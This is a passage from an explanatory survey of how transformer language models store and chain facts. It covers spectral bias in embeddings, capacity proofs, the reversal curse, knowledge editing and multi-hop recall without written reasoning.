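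To see how the bias can arise, put the embeddings into a matrix V with one row for each node. A training step with learning rate η adds ηCV to it, where

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

D⁻¹A contains the true probability of each node following each other node, and P contains the model's predictions, so C measures the model's errors. If the embeddings start out large and nearly at right angles to each other, each node scores far higher with itself than with any other node. P is then close to the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues of C are zero or negative. A training step multiplies the part of the embeddings along each eigenvector by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the parts with the most negative eigenvalues shrink fastest.

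On the ring of 15 nodes, the eigenvectors are waves, like the seasonal waves that put the months in a circle. At the start, λ is about −0.17 for a wave that goes up and down once around the ring, and about −3.96 for one that goes up and down seven times. If these values stayed fixed, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would leave 84% of the first wave and 2% of the second.

As training goes on, the embeddings become less separate, the predictions in P spread out to other nodes, and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. The eigenvalues of the slow waves reach zero first, and the slow waves then stop shrinking. By then the fast waves have mostly disappeared, so a circle remains.

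Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe their proof as informal. It relies on the eigenvectors staying the same throughout training, which they observed but could not explain. If training continues long enough, the model may also collapse towards a pattern that gives every node the same value. More importantly, the model in this analysis has no middle matrix, and so no ordinary lookup table as an alternative to the map, which means the analysis can't explain why deeper networks favour the map. They conjecture that a transformer has the same spectral bias, and that its maps are messier because it mixes them with some associative memory.

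Part of the mess is a zigzag, in which neighbours are far apart while nodes two steps away are close together. It comes from the negative eigenvalues. In the four-node path, the eigenvector for −1.618 is (0.37, −0.60, 0.60, −0.37), which changes sign at every step. A network with a middle matrix can use such a pattern to cancel the unwanted score of each node with itself. If every node also has an edge to itself, this correction is unnecessary. All the eigenvalues rise by 1, so −1.618 becomes −0.618 and the zigzag loses most of its weight. When the researchers added self-edges to the ring, the zigzag largely disappeared.

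### When the lookup table wins

A network does not always learn a geometric map of the graph. On the 15-node ring, a network whose embeddings started out small, as they do in GPT models, formed a map without any regularization. With a lower learning rate, the map was weaker but still present. When the embeddings started out 50 times larger and the learning rate was low, the network stored the ring purely as a lookup table, and its embeddings stayed at right angles to one another. Raising the learning rate or adding strong weight decay restored the map. Dropout combined with a somewhat higher learning rate had a similar effect.

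Small steps may hardly move large embeddings, leaving the middle matrix to store the edges. The starting size of the embeddings is therefore probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why a network with small embeddings builds a map when a lookup table would also fit the data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that a subtler measure of simplicity, such as how little the error rises when the weights change slightly, might favour the map. They leave this question open, along with how to measure the mixture of the two forms of storage in a deep network.

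A model that stores more than a graph's edges may also treat unconnected nodes as connected. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) reports that six-layer transformers trained on a fixed graph first produced almost perfect paths, then steadily got worse as training continued. They had begun to jump straight between nodes several steps apart, as if an edge connected them. We might expect this if a map's scores for distant nodes, such as the 0.22 between A and C, became too high, but the result doesn't establish that geometry was the cause. A map could also make a single edge harder to edit, because moving one node's vector changes its score with every other node.

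### From symbolic graphs to text

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained their fairly small path-star models from scratch on one kind of graph and its branching variant. They warn that it is unclear whether the findings extend to natural language, where names span several tokens and the same relation can be worded in many ways.

Real facts also have a relation label and a direction. A dot product is the same in either order, so on its own it can't distinguish "Rome is the capital of Italy" from "Italy is the capital of Rome", or "capital of" from "largest city of". A language model would also need something specific to each relation, such as the matrices and offsets of the linear schemes. Ravfogel and colleagues have since argued that transformers can recall facts from structured embeddings when the same entity takes part in several relations.

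The best support from text comes from the word associations that put the months in a circle. According to Karkada and colleagues, word-vector methods learn the leading eigenvectors of the table of associations, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. We placed the four nodes above the same way, using edges instead of associations. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to explain why some language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

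These results make it likely that a similar spectral bias affects models trained on text, but they don't show that language models store isolated facts geometrically. Seasonal words make the associations between months highly redundant, so a circle is a much shorter description than a table of them. The geometry in the path-star models is puzzling because their training data had no such redundancy.

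Models trained on text are also much worse at chaining facts from memory than facts given in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, without letting them write out their reasoning. The models answered 37–64% of two-step questions correctly, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps correctly.

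This is the reverse of the path-star results, where models succeeded with a graph in their weights and failed with one in the prompt. But the path-star models had many advantages. They were trained on a single type of question across thousands of arms, saw every edge repeatedly in both directions, and had only one relation to learn. A chain of ordinary facts might go from a book to its author, then to the author's mother, then to her birthplace. Even if the model had a good map of each relation, it would still have to get from one map to the next.

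## Proofs about how much room stored facts need

The path-star models had only one kind of link to store. In a knowledge graph, an entity takes part in many relations, and a position that suits one relation may not suit another. Ravfogel and colleagues prove results about how large the parts of a transformer must be to store such facts, first for single facts and then for chains of facts.

### The problem

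There are N subjects and R relations. Each relation is a random one-to-one assignment of subjects to answers, and all relations use the same N entities as answers. Given a subject and a relation, the model must produce the answer as the next token.

Random assignments have no patterns to exploit, so we can calculate exactly how much information they contain. One relation over N subjects can take N! forms, so R relations hold R log₂(N!) bits. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 65,536 facts and about 692,000 bits. Rearranging the vectors can change which part of the model holds these bits, but it cannot lower the total.

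### Facts in the weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings can store every fact if the number of weights in either its attention block or its MLP grows in proportion to the number of facts, N times R, apart from logarithmic factors.

In the version that relies on attention, the subject's token contributes the sum of the vectors for all its answers, and the relation's token contributes the sum for all the answers that fit the relation. Only the right answer is in both sums, so it scores highest. This works only if each relation has its own set of answers, as with presidents and capitals. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda described attention heads in language models that combine in a similar way. In the other version, attention adds the subject's vector to the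 relation's, and the MLP acts as a lookup table that maps each sum to its answer. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) adds that gradient descent can reach this capacity under certain conditions.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that their constructions are close to the best possible, but their count leaves out the embeddings. They asked whether non-random embeddings would allow more efficient constructions. Ravfogel and colleagues studied that question and allowed relations to share answers.

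### Facts in the subject's vector

If training can adjust the embeddings, one layer is enough, with an embedding dimension of 6R log₂N + 1 and an MLP whose width grows only as R log N. The proof gives each entity a code of 6 log₂N entries, each 1 or −1. Codes of this length can differ enough that the output head always gives the correct one the highest score. A subject's vector consists of the codes of its R answers, one after another, followed by a 0. The vector for relation number j has j in the last place and zeros everywhere else.

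Attention adds the two vectors, and the MLP then has to keep block j and erase the rest. It replaces each entry v in block ℓ with

[v − 2|j − ℓ|]₊ − [−v − 2|j − ℓ|]₊

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In block j the penalty 2|j − ℓ| is 0, and v comes through unchanged. In every other block the penalty is at least 2, which makes both brackets 0 because v is only ever 1 or −1. Adding the blocks together leaves the code of the right answer.

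Suppose four colleagues draw lots twice, first for who buys a present for whom (relation 1) and then for who writes a card to whom (relation 2). For four people, codes with two entries are enough:

- Ana = (1, 1)
- Ben = (1, −1)
- Cleo = (−1, 1)
- Dan = (−1, −1)

Ana buys for Ben and writes to Cleo, so her subject vector is (1, −1, −1, 1, 0). Adding the vector for the card relation, (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), gives (1, −1, −1, 1, 2). The first block has a penalty of 2 and becomes (0, 0). The second block has no penalty and stays at (−1, 1), which represents Cleo. With relation 1, the buying relation, the same steps leave (1, −1), which represents Ben.

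If Ana draws Dan's name for the card instead, the last block of her vector changes to (−1, −1) and everything else stays the same. The MLP only selects a block and contains nothing specific to any of the four people. Attention could also select the block, with one head for each relation.

The word "logarithmic" could mislead here, because the embedding table has N rows of about 6R log₂N numbers and so still grows with the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar. The saving is in computation, because a model reads only one row of the table for each token but multiplies by the whole MLP.

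The construction also suggests why an LRE might work. A matrix that copies one block out of the subject's vector recovers the answer for that relation. A vector that adds the R answers together in shared coordinates, so that they are in superposition, works just as well if a different matrix can recover each one.

### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will produce them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations and embedding dimensions from 32 to 768. They measured accuracy on the training facts because the facts were random, so a model couldn't infer unseen facts from the ones it had learned.

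Learned embeddings reached 99% recall with 64 dimensions, and 128 were enough for perfect recall at every number of relations tested. With the subjects' embeddings frozen at their random starting values, 16 relations needed 512 dimensions. The theorem's formula gives 1,153 for this case, so it is far from tight.

They then fixed the number of relations at eight and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768 to find the smallest embedding dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, this dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had a fixed width, and roughly as the square root of that number when the MLP widened with the embeddings. Both rates imply that the number of MLP weights grows in proportion to the number of facts.

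The model with learned embeddings recalled 99% of the facts for 16 relations, using 64 dimensions and well under a million trainable weights. The model with frozen embeddings recalled only 55%, even though it had 256 dimensions and roughly 1.6 million trainable weights, including the output head. The gap therefore can't be explained by freezing leaving fewer weights to train.

The learned embeddings also had the predicted structure. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from the subject's embedding to the answer's vector and tested it on other subjects. The map was almost always right when the model had enough dimensions to learn the facts. This was true even with 512 dimensions or more, where the frozen models had recalled every fact without help from the embeddings, so lack of room in the MLP can't be the only reason the facts end up in the embeddings. As with the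 path-star graphs, nobody has fully explained why this happens.

### New facts for an old MLP

With these maps, researchers can swap one answer in a subject's vector, as Hernandez and colleagues did with Miles Davis's instrument. Ravfogel and colleagues also checked the subject's other facts. In models with enough capacity, the prediction for the edited relation generally changed to the new answer, and the predictions for the other relations didn't change. As with LREs, the edits worked best when they inverted only the directions to which the map responds most strongly.

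The transfer test froze the whole trained model except the subjects' embeddings and drew a new random assignment of answers to subjects for every relation. Each subject then got a new embedding, calculated without further training as the vector from which the old maps came closest to producing the new answers. Accuracy on the new facts was substantial, even though the frozen MLP had never processed them. If the MLP had been storing the old facts, accuracy should have been at chance. The same procedure failed in models that had learned the original facts with frozen embeddings.

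This test is the best evidence that the MLP had become a selector. A probe would be weaker evidence because it could have found the answers in the embeddings even if the model ignored them. But the test kept the same entities and relations, so it doesn't show that the MLP could handle a relation it had never learned.

MLPs can also store facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct an MLP that stores F facts with about F log F weights, which matches the theoretical minimum. They prove that a transformer can use this MLP even when attention passes on a slightly noisy version of the subject's vector. In a test with books and their authors, they replaced a one-layer transformer's MLP with one that stored different authors for some books, and the model gave the new authors without further training.

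That is the transfer test in reverse, with the rest of the model fixed and a new MLP supplying the facts. But Garcia and colleagues had trained the transformer around a frozen MLP that already contained the facts. Their result shows that a transformer can work this way, but it is little evidence about which arrangement training would produce if it could adjust the whole model.

### Errors when the vectors are too small

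The construction also predicts that recall will fail when a subject's vector has too few dimensions. The R answers in the vector then overlap, and the MLP gets a mixture of them instead of a single answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues classified the errors of models with 16 relations and 24, 32 or 48 dimensions. In 78–84% of the errors, the model gave an answer that belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation, such as naming Ben when asked about Ana's card. Random wrong answers would fit this pattern 0.37% of the time. With 48 dimensions, the model was right 59% of the time. It gave 36% of its probability to the correct answer and 34% to the subject's other answers, so it had often narrowed the choice to the right subject's answers without identifying the relation.

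At about the same accuracy, this mistake accounted for 39% of errors in models with frozen embeddings, compared with 84% in models with learned embeddings. Still, 39% is about a hundred times the chance rate, so the mistake alone doesn't show that a model uses geometric storage.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that these errors resemble the hallucinations of language models, which might confuse one capital city with another, but they leave this conjecture for others to test. Their example doesn't fit the main result very well. Answering "Madrid" for the capital of France uses the right relation with the wrong subject, while the usual error in their models would be closer to naming France's largest river. Only about 3% of the errors gave the answer for a subject with a nearby vector.

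Nichani and colleagues found an error closer to the example, but it occurs during training. When there are many more subjects than relations, their simplified model first learns which answers fit a relation and ignores the subject, so it would give a random country's capital for France. They also call this hallucination. The error depends on the training method. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves that under ordinary gradient descent, the subject takes about √(N/R) times as long to learn as the relation. An idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer, almost removes the delay, and an idealized version of the widely used Adam can reverse the order for some embeddings.

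### Chains of facts

Suppose Ana buys for Ben, and Ben writes his card to Dan. To work out who gets a card from the person Ana buys for, the model needs information about Ben, but the prompt contains only Ana's name. If the model has to reply immediately, it can look up only the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt, so everything about Ben must come from Ana's vector or from the weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let D be the number of bits in one token's embedding, W the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights, and k the number of steps in the chain. Then both of these must hold:

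W ≥ (R − 1)N log₂(N/e) − ND − RD

W ≥ p[Rᵏ(log₂N − 1) − D] − RD

where p is N/(2R²ᵏ), rounded down. The first comes from counting the possible sets of facts. There are (N!)ᴿ of them, and at most N! can agree on every k-step question, so the weights and embeddings together need enough bits to tell the remaining possibilities apart. The second considers only p subjects, chosen so that the entities within k steps of one never overlap with those of another. Each has Rᵏ answers to k-step questions, and the embeddings of other entities can't help because they are not in the prompt.

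Ignoring logarithms, this gives three cases. If D is less than R, a subject's vector is too small to hold even its direct answers, and the weights must hold at least on the order of N log N bits. If D is between R and Rᵏ, the first bound no longer applies, and the second requires only about N/Rᵏ bits. If D is more than Rᵏ, the vector has room for the answer to every k-step question about its subject, and neither bound applies.

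The middle regime is by far the weakest part of the result. With a million subjects, ten relations and two steps, the weights need about 166 million bits if the embeddings are tiny. The first bound reaches zero when each embedding has about 166 bits. At that size, the second bound requires fewer than 90,000 bits in the weights, and it reaches zero at around 1,600 bits per embedding. The true requirement probably doesn't fall that abruptly, but Ravfogel and colleagues leave the gap open. With 4,096 subjects and two steps, the second bound places no requirement on the weights when there are more than six relations.

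At the two extremes, they describe transformers that come close to the bound. The sizes below are for 2,048 subjects, 16 relations and four steps.

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in the MLP | 4 | 24 | 33,000 |
| All four-step answers in the subject's vector | 4 | 720,905 | 721,000 |
| Writing out intermediate answers | 1 | 201 | 180 |

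The lookup table has one neuron for each pair of subject and relation, and each layer uses the table to take one step. In the second method, the subject's vector contains the answers to all 65,536 possible four-step questions about it, and each layer keeps one-sixteenth of the remaining answers.

The third method is chain of thought, in which the model writes each intermediate answer before continuing. Once it has written "Ben", that name is part of its input, and the embedding table supplies Ben's vector with all his direct answers, so the model takes only one step at a time, using the same selector as before. The lower bound doesn't apply, because it assumes the model can look up only the tokens in the original prompt.

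Some measurements of trained models fit this account. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, estimated how much information small transformers stored about fictional people. Models that answered two-step questions directly seemed to store each fact twice, once for each step, while models that wrote out the intermediate answer seemed to store it once. The estimate assumes a capacity of 2 bits per weight, although the capacity measured on single facts was only about 1.6. Johnston and colleagues do not consider the estimate conclusive.

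Ravfogel and colleagues' own test is harder to interpret. With 256 dimensions and learned embeddings, one-layer models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. Accuracy fell sharply without the written steps, and Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings being too small. But both of their constructions for direct answers need one layer per step, so the failure could also be due to the models having only one layer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) prove a separate lower bound on depth that grows with the number of steps. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, however, that bound would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million facts.

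The theorem explains even less about why chain of thought helps large models recall facts, although Ravfogel and colleagues offer it as one explanation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning improved answers to single-step questions, where the theorem predicts no benefit. They found no evidence of a larger gain on more complex questions, but they had few of those. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, even though the repeated phrase names no intermediate entity. Reasoning that recalled related facts helped more, and in that case the model may benefit from having looked up further names.

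### From random facts to real ones

The proofs give every entity its own token. A name like "Miles Davis" has several tokens, which it shares with other names, so no single row of the embedding table can hold his instrument and birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the combined answers may form in the middle layers instead. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the early MLP blocks were the main source of the information added to the subject's hidden state. If they also form the combined answers, they would have to store the facts, which takes the extra weights that learned embeddings avoid. A deep model might therefore store facts in early MLPs and select among them in later blocks, which a one-layer proof can't describe.

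The way entities are named affects how well linear maps can recover facts about them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences stating real facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Linear maps identified the first word of the answer in 71% of held-out cases when applied to the embeddings of a name's tokens, and in 52% when applied to the hidden states after the layer. In a similar experiment that gave each entity a single token, the figure was over 97%.

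Real facts are also correlated. Someone's birthplace often predicts their language and citizenship, so a model could save room by letting those attributes share coordinates. The main theorems require perfect recall of every fact, but a language model can perform well without recalling rare ones. For simple pairs, Nichani and colleagues show that when the frequencies of associations follow a power law, a memory with limited room can get close to the lowest possible error by storing only the most common ones.

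The number of relations may be a harder limit, because the dimension has to grow in proportion to it and the experiments tested no more than 16. With 4,096 subjects, near-perfect recall required about four dimensions per relation. At that rate, the 1,345 relations in Bordes and colleagues' extract of Freebase would require about 5,400 dimensions, more than the 4,096 in GPT-J, and a larger set of entities would require more. The construction reserves a block for every relation, even though most entities have answers for only a few of them.

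## Chained and reversed facts

If a knowledge graph records that Rome is the capital of Italy and that Italy borders France, a user can follow the first fact backwards, from Italy to Rome, or chain the two facts to get from Rome to France. A language model that has learned the same facts can't necessarily do either. Researchers have tested both abilities by asking models for facts in reverse and asking questions that chain two facts.

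### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each test fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. They then described a person and asked for the name. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data didn't help.

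The models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic. The likely cause of the failure is next-token training. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film after the name, but not the reverse.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

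The gap is smaller in later models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to the answer. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% of reversed ones. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. These facts may well appear in both orders elsewhere in the training data, so the result doesn't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

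On multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that the models can work forwards from the options. If the question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club and "Oasis" is an option, the model can go from Oasis to the club. It may do the same when it reasons, by writing down candidates and checking them.

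### Word order or meaning?

A model could fail on a reversed question because the names come in an unfamiliar order, or because it hasn't learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small transformers from scratch on invented people. After "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in order, while "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation with the names reversed.

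The models did far better when the names stayed in the order used in training. The gap was similar for symmetric relations such as friendship, where there is no inverse to learn. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. A diffusion language model, which doesn't generate text from left to right, showed no gap when recalling facts about people. Word order seems to be the main problem.

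The models still had to learn the inverse relations, which took varied data. Zhu and colleagues gave them a fact about unfamiliar people and asked them to complete its inverse. After training on 10,000 small graphs, accuracy was 95% if the text used ten versions of each graph's description, but 13.5% if it used one. They caution that simple name matching could solve some of these prompts.

### Training a model to reverse facts

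One remedy is to train on the text backwards as well, keeping names intact (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). Another is to hide some words and train the model to restore them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that this works only if the hidden words sometimes include the name that the reversed question asks for. When they never hid that name, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test.

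Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the model had stored a single fact it could use in both directions. Just before the answer, the MLP activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Given the difference between two facts' activations, a linear classifier also struggled to tell whether one fact was the reverse of the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stores the two directions separately. But the two activations help produce different names, so we would expect some distance between them even if both answers came from one stored link.

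Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, but no reversed text. A model with one billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. They also proved that the method works in a one-layer transformer, assuming that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are opposites.

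A simplified example with one couple and no relation vectors gives the idea. Each column is the name in the question, and each row is a possible answer:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | x |
| **Bob** | 1 | 1 |

The model learns the score of 1 for Bob in Alice's column from "Alice's husband is Bob", and the two diagonal scores from the identity sentences. No training sentence specifies x, the score for the reversed fact. Gradient descent favours tables with a small nuclear norm, the sum of their singular values. Here the norm is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the table with the smallest norm includes the reversed fact. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal can be 0, and the norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0.

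### Bilinear structure in family trees

Transposing the matrix of a bilinear relation reverses the relation. Kim and colleagues looked for bilinear structure in transformers with 12 layers and 206 million parameters, trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family has ten people. Two couples each have a son and a daughter. A child of one couple marries a child of the other, and they also have a son and a daughter. The training text states eight relations between family members in bare sentences such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", which means that Emily's husband is Curtis.

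For 500 of the families, the training data contained all 36 facts. For the other 500, Kim and colleagues left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers and tested the model on them. If the model has learned that Jacob's son is Dalton, it should be able to answer that Dalton's father is Jacob.

All 27 models learned their training facts perfectly. Their success on the missing facts depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Every model with a weight decay below 1 failed. At higher values, up to 6, some models reached almost 100% and others failed, even when only the random seed differed. These are strong settings; Zhu and colleagues used 0.1.

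Kim and colleagues then compared models that scored above 98% with models that scored below 40%. For each relation and layer, they estimated an LRE, a single offset and a bilinear matrix from 125 families and tested them on 125 others. Chance was one third, because a probe that recognized the family and the relation but ignored the subject would have three candidates to choose from.

In the successful models, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked at over 95% in layers 6 to 9. The LRE and offset probes averaged near or below chance, although the offset worked for husbands and wives. In the unsuccessful models, all three probes did badly, except for the LRE on a few relations in some models. The bilinear matrices from the successful models also combined in the same way as the relations. The transpose of the "husband" matrix worked for "wife", and the product of the "husband" and "mother" matrices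 worked for "father". This is better evidence of structure than the probe scores alone, because the combined matrices were not fitted to the relations they were tested on.

The comparison between the probes was less even, because Kim and colleagues fitted the bilinear matrices to labelled facts but calculated the LREs from the model's own derivatives. A transposed bilinear matrix is also a linear map from the subject to the correct object within a layer, so the LRE's failure shows only that the model's computation from the subject to its final output isn't close to linear.

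Two features of the data probably helped the structure form. All the families have the same shape, so a person's vector could encode the family and a place in it, and one matrix per relation could connect the places. The models also saw each family's facts together in one document, in 1,000 shuffled orders, so any name in a family could come before any other, whereas Berglund and colleagues' models saw each fact as an isolated sentence. Kim and colleagues therefore show that a transformer can learn to reverse facts under favourable conditions, but leave open whether large pretrained models have the same structure.

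### What happens after an edit

Kim and colleagues used the same models to test whether the structure affects edits. In each model, they made 50 separate edits, each replacing one woman's husband with another member of the family. They made each edit by training the output weights of a single MLP on the new fact.

If Emily's husband changes from Curtis to Cody, Cody's wife should now be Emily, and Emily's children should have Cody as their father. (In these families, a mother's husband is always the father of her children. After a real remarriage, the father should stay the same.) Models with and without bilinear structure both learned the new husband almost perfectly. The dependent facts usually changed too in models with the structure, but almost never in those without it. The models with the structure also kept more of their unrelated facts intact.

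Across the models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe correlated closely with how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). This correlation may partly reflect the split between models that had learned the family rules and models that had not. Kim and colleagues did not test whether removing the bilinear structure from a successful model would stop edits from spreading. Edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to change a person's vector while the model is still building it.

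### Two steps in one pass

How well pretrained models chain facts depends partly on whether they can write out the intermediate answers. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in one pass, a model must identify the performer as John Lennon in its hidden states and use that intermediate result to find his spouse.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model chained the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the correct answer, the United States, because Johansson's name often appears with it. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

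In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden states of Llama and Pythia models as they answered such questions. They removed questions that a model could answer without the subject or without the first relation. They then copied hidden states into a second prompt designed to make the model describe the entity a state represents. At the last token of a phrase like "the performer of Imagine", this method recovered the middle entity (here, Lennon) for 41–78% of the questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the middle entity could first be recovered at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer appeared at the prompt's last token at layer 16.9.

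This suggests that the model may fail when it finds Lennon late because the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to process it. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

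That figure is an upper limit, because it counts the best result from many attempts. The direct evidence that the middle entity appears later when models fail is mixed. It did so on average in four of the six models, though sometimes by only a fraction of a layer, and it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

Models can also skip the middle entity. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studied tasks such as going from a book's title to its author's year of birth. The models sometimes computed the middle entity, here the author, and sometimes seemed to go straight to the answer. The direct route was more common when a simple map led from the subject's embedding to the answer's vector in the output head. The two relations then behave like one, and changing the fact about the middle entity might not change the answer.

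### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Nobody controls which facts are chained together in a pretrained model's training text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-step questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in a chain.

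The test questions were new combinations. The table gives the results for the standard model and for a modified one with looped layers:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Partial success, later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

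The standard model could therefore use an unpractised fact for the first step but not for the second, although it knew all the facts.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined the vector for the middle entity at layer 5, by which point the model had usually identified that entity. Several facts can lead to the same entity. For example, John Lennon is both the performer of "Imagine" and the father of Sean Lennon. The researchers replaced the vector produced from one fact with the vector produced from another fact about the same entity, then checked whether the model's final answer was still correct.

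Early in training, swapping Lennon's vectors between facts usually failed, so the model represented him differently in each fact. Vectors from practised facts became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer new questions built from two practised facts. Vectors from unpractised facts became interchangeable later, as the model improved on questions that began with an unpractised fact.

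Convergence solves only the first step of a chained question. When the model learns "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" as a single fact, the lower layers find Ono, and the upper layers only have to pass that answer to the output. In a chained question, the model identifies Lennon at layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up his spouse. They have learned to do this for practised facts, but not for this one. This account fits Johnston and colleagues' estimate that models store each fact twice when they answer two-step questions directly.

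Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by training only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, with hidden states as input instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially. The looped model avoids this extra training by using the same weights for its top four layers as for its bottom four, so both can look up the same facts. This requires the model to represent a middle entity much like a name in the prompt, and the cosine similarity between the two rose from about 0 to 0.81. On real facts from Wikidata, looped models answered 62–66% of questions correctly when both facts were unpractised.

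In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not chain two invented facts from fine-tuning in one pass, but could sometimes chain an invented fact with a real one. Zhang and colleagues' account explains this success well if the real fact comes second, because the model may already have had practice using that fact as a second step during pretraining.

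### Recent models without written reasoning

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested newer models on chains of real facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

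Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt suppressed it by starting the model's answer for it and rejecting any response that returned reasoning. Some reasoning may still have gone undetected, though the chance is small. These models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better, although Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on this test than Opus 4.

The higher scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro came from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. Repeating the question had a similar benefit in other models. With either change, information still passes through each layer only once before the answer, so the extra tokens can't send a middle entity back to the lower layers the way Biran and colleagues' copying did. They may help the model find the middle entity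 sooner, or let it try several routes to the answer in parallel.

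## Models trained on board games

Chained questions test whether a model can find one fact and use it to look up another. Tracking a board game takes a much longer chain, because the effect of each move depends on the moves before it. Several groups have trained small transformers only on lists of moves to find out whether the models keep track of the board.

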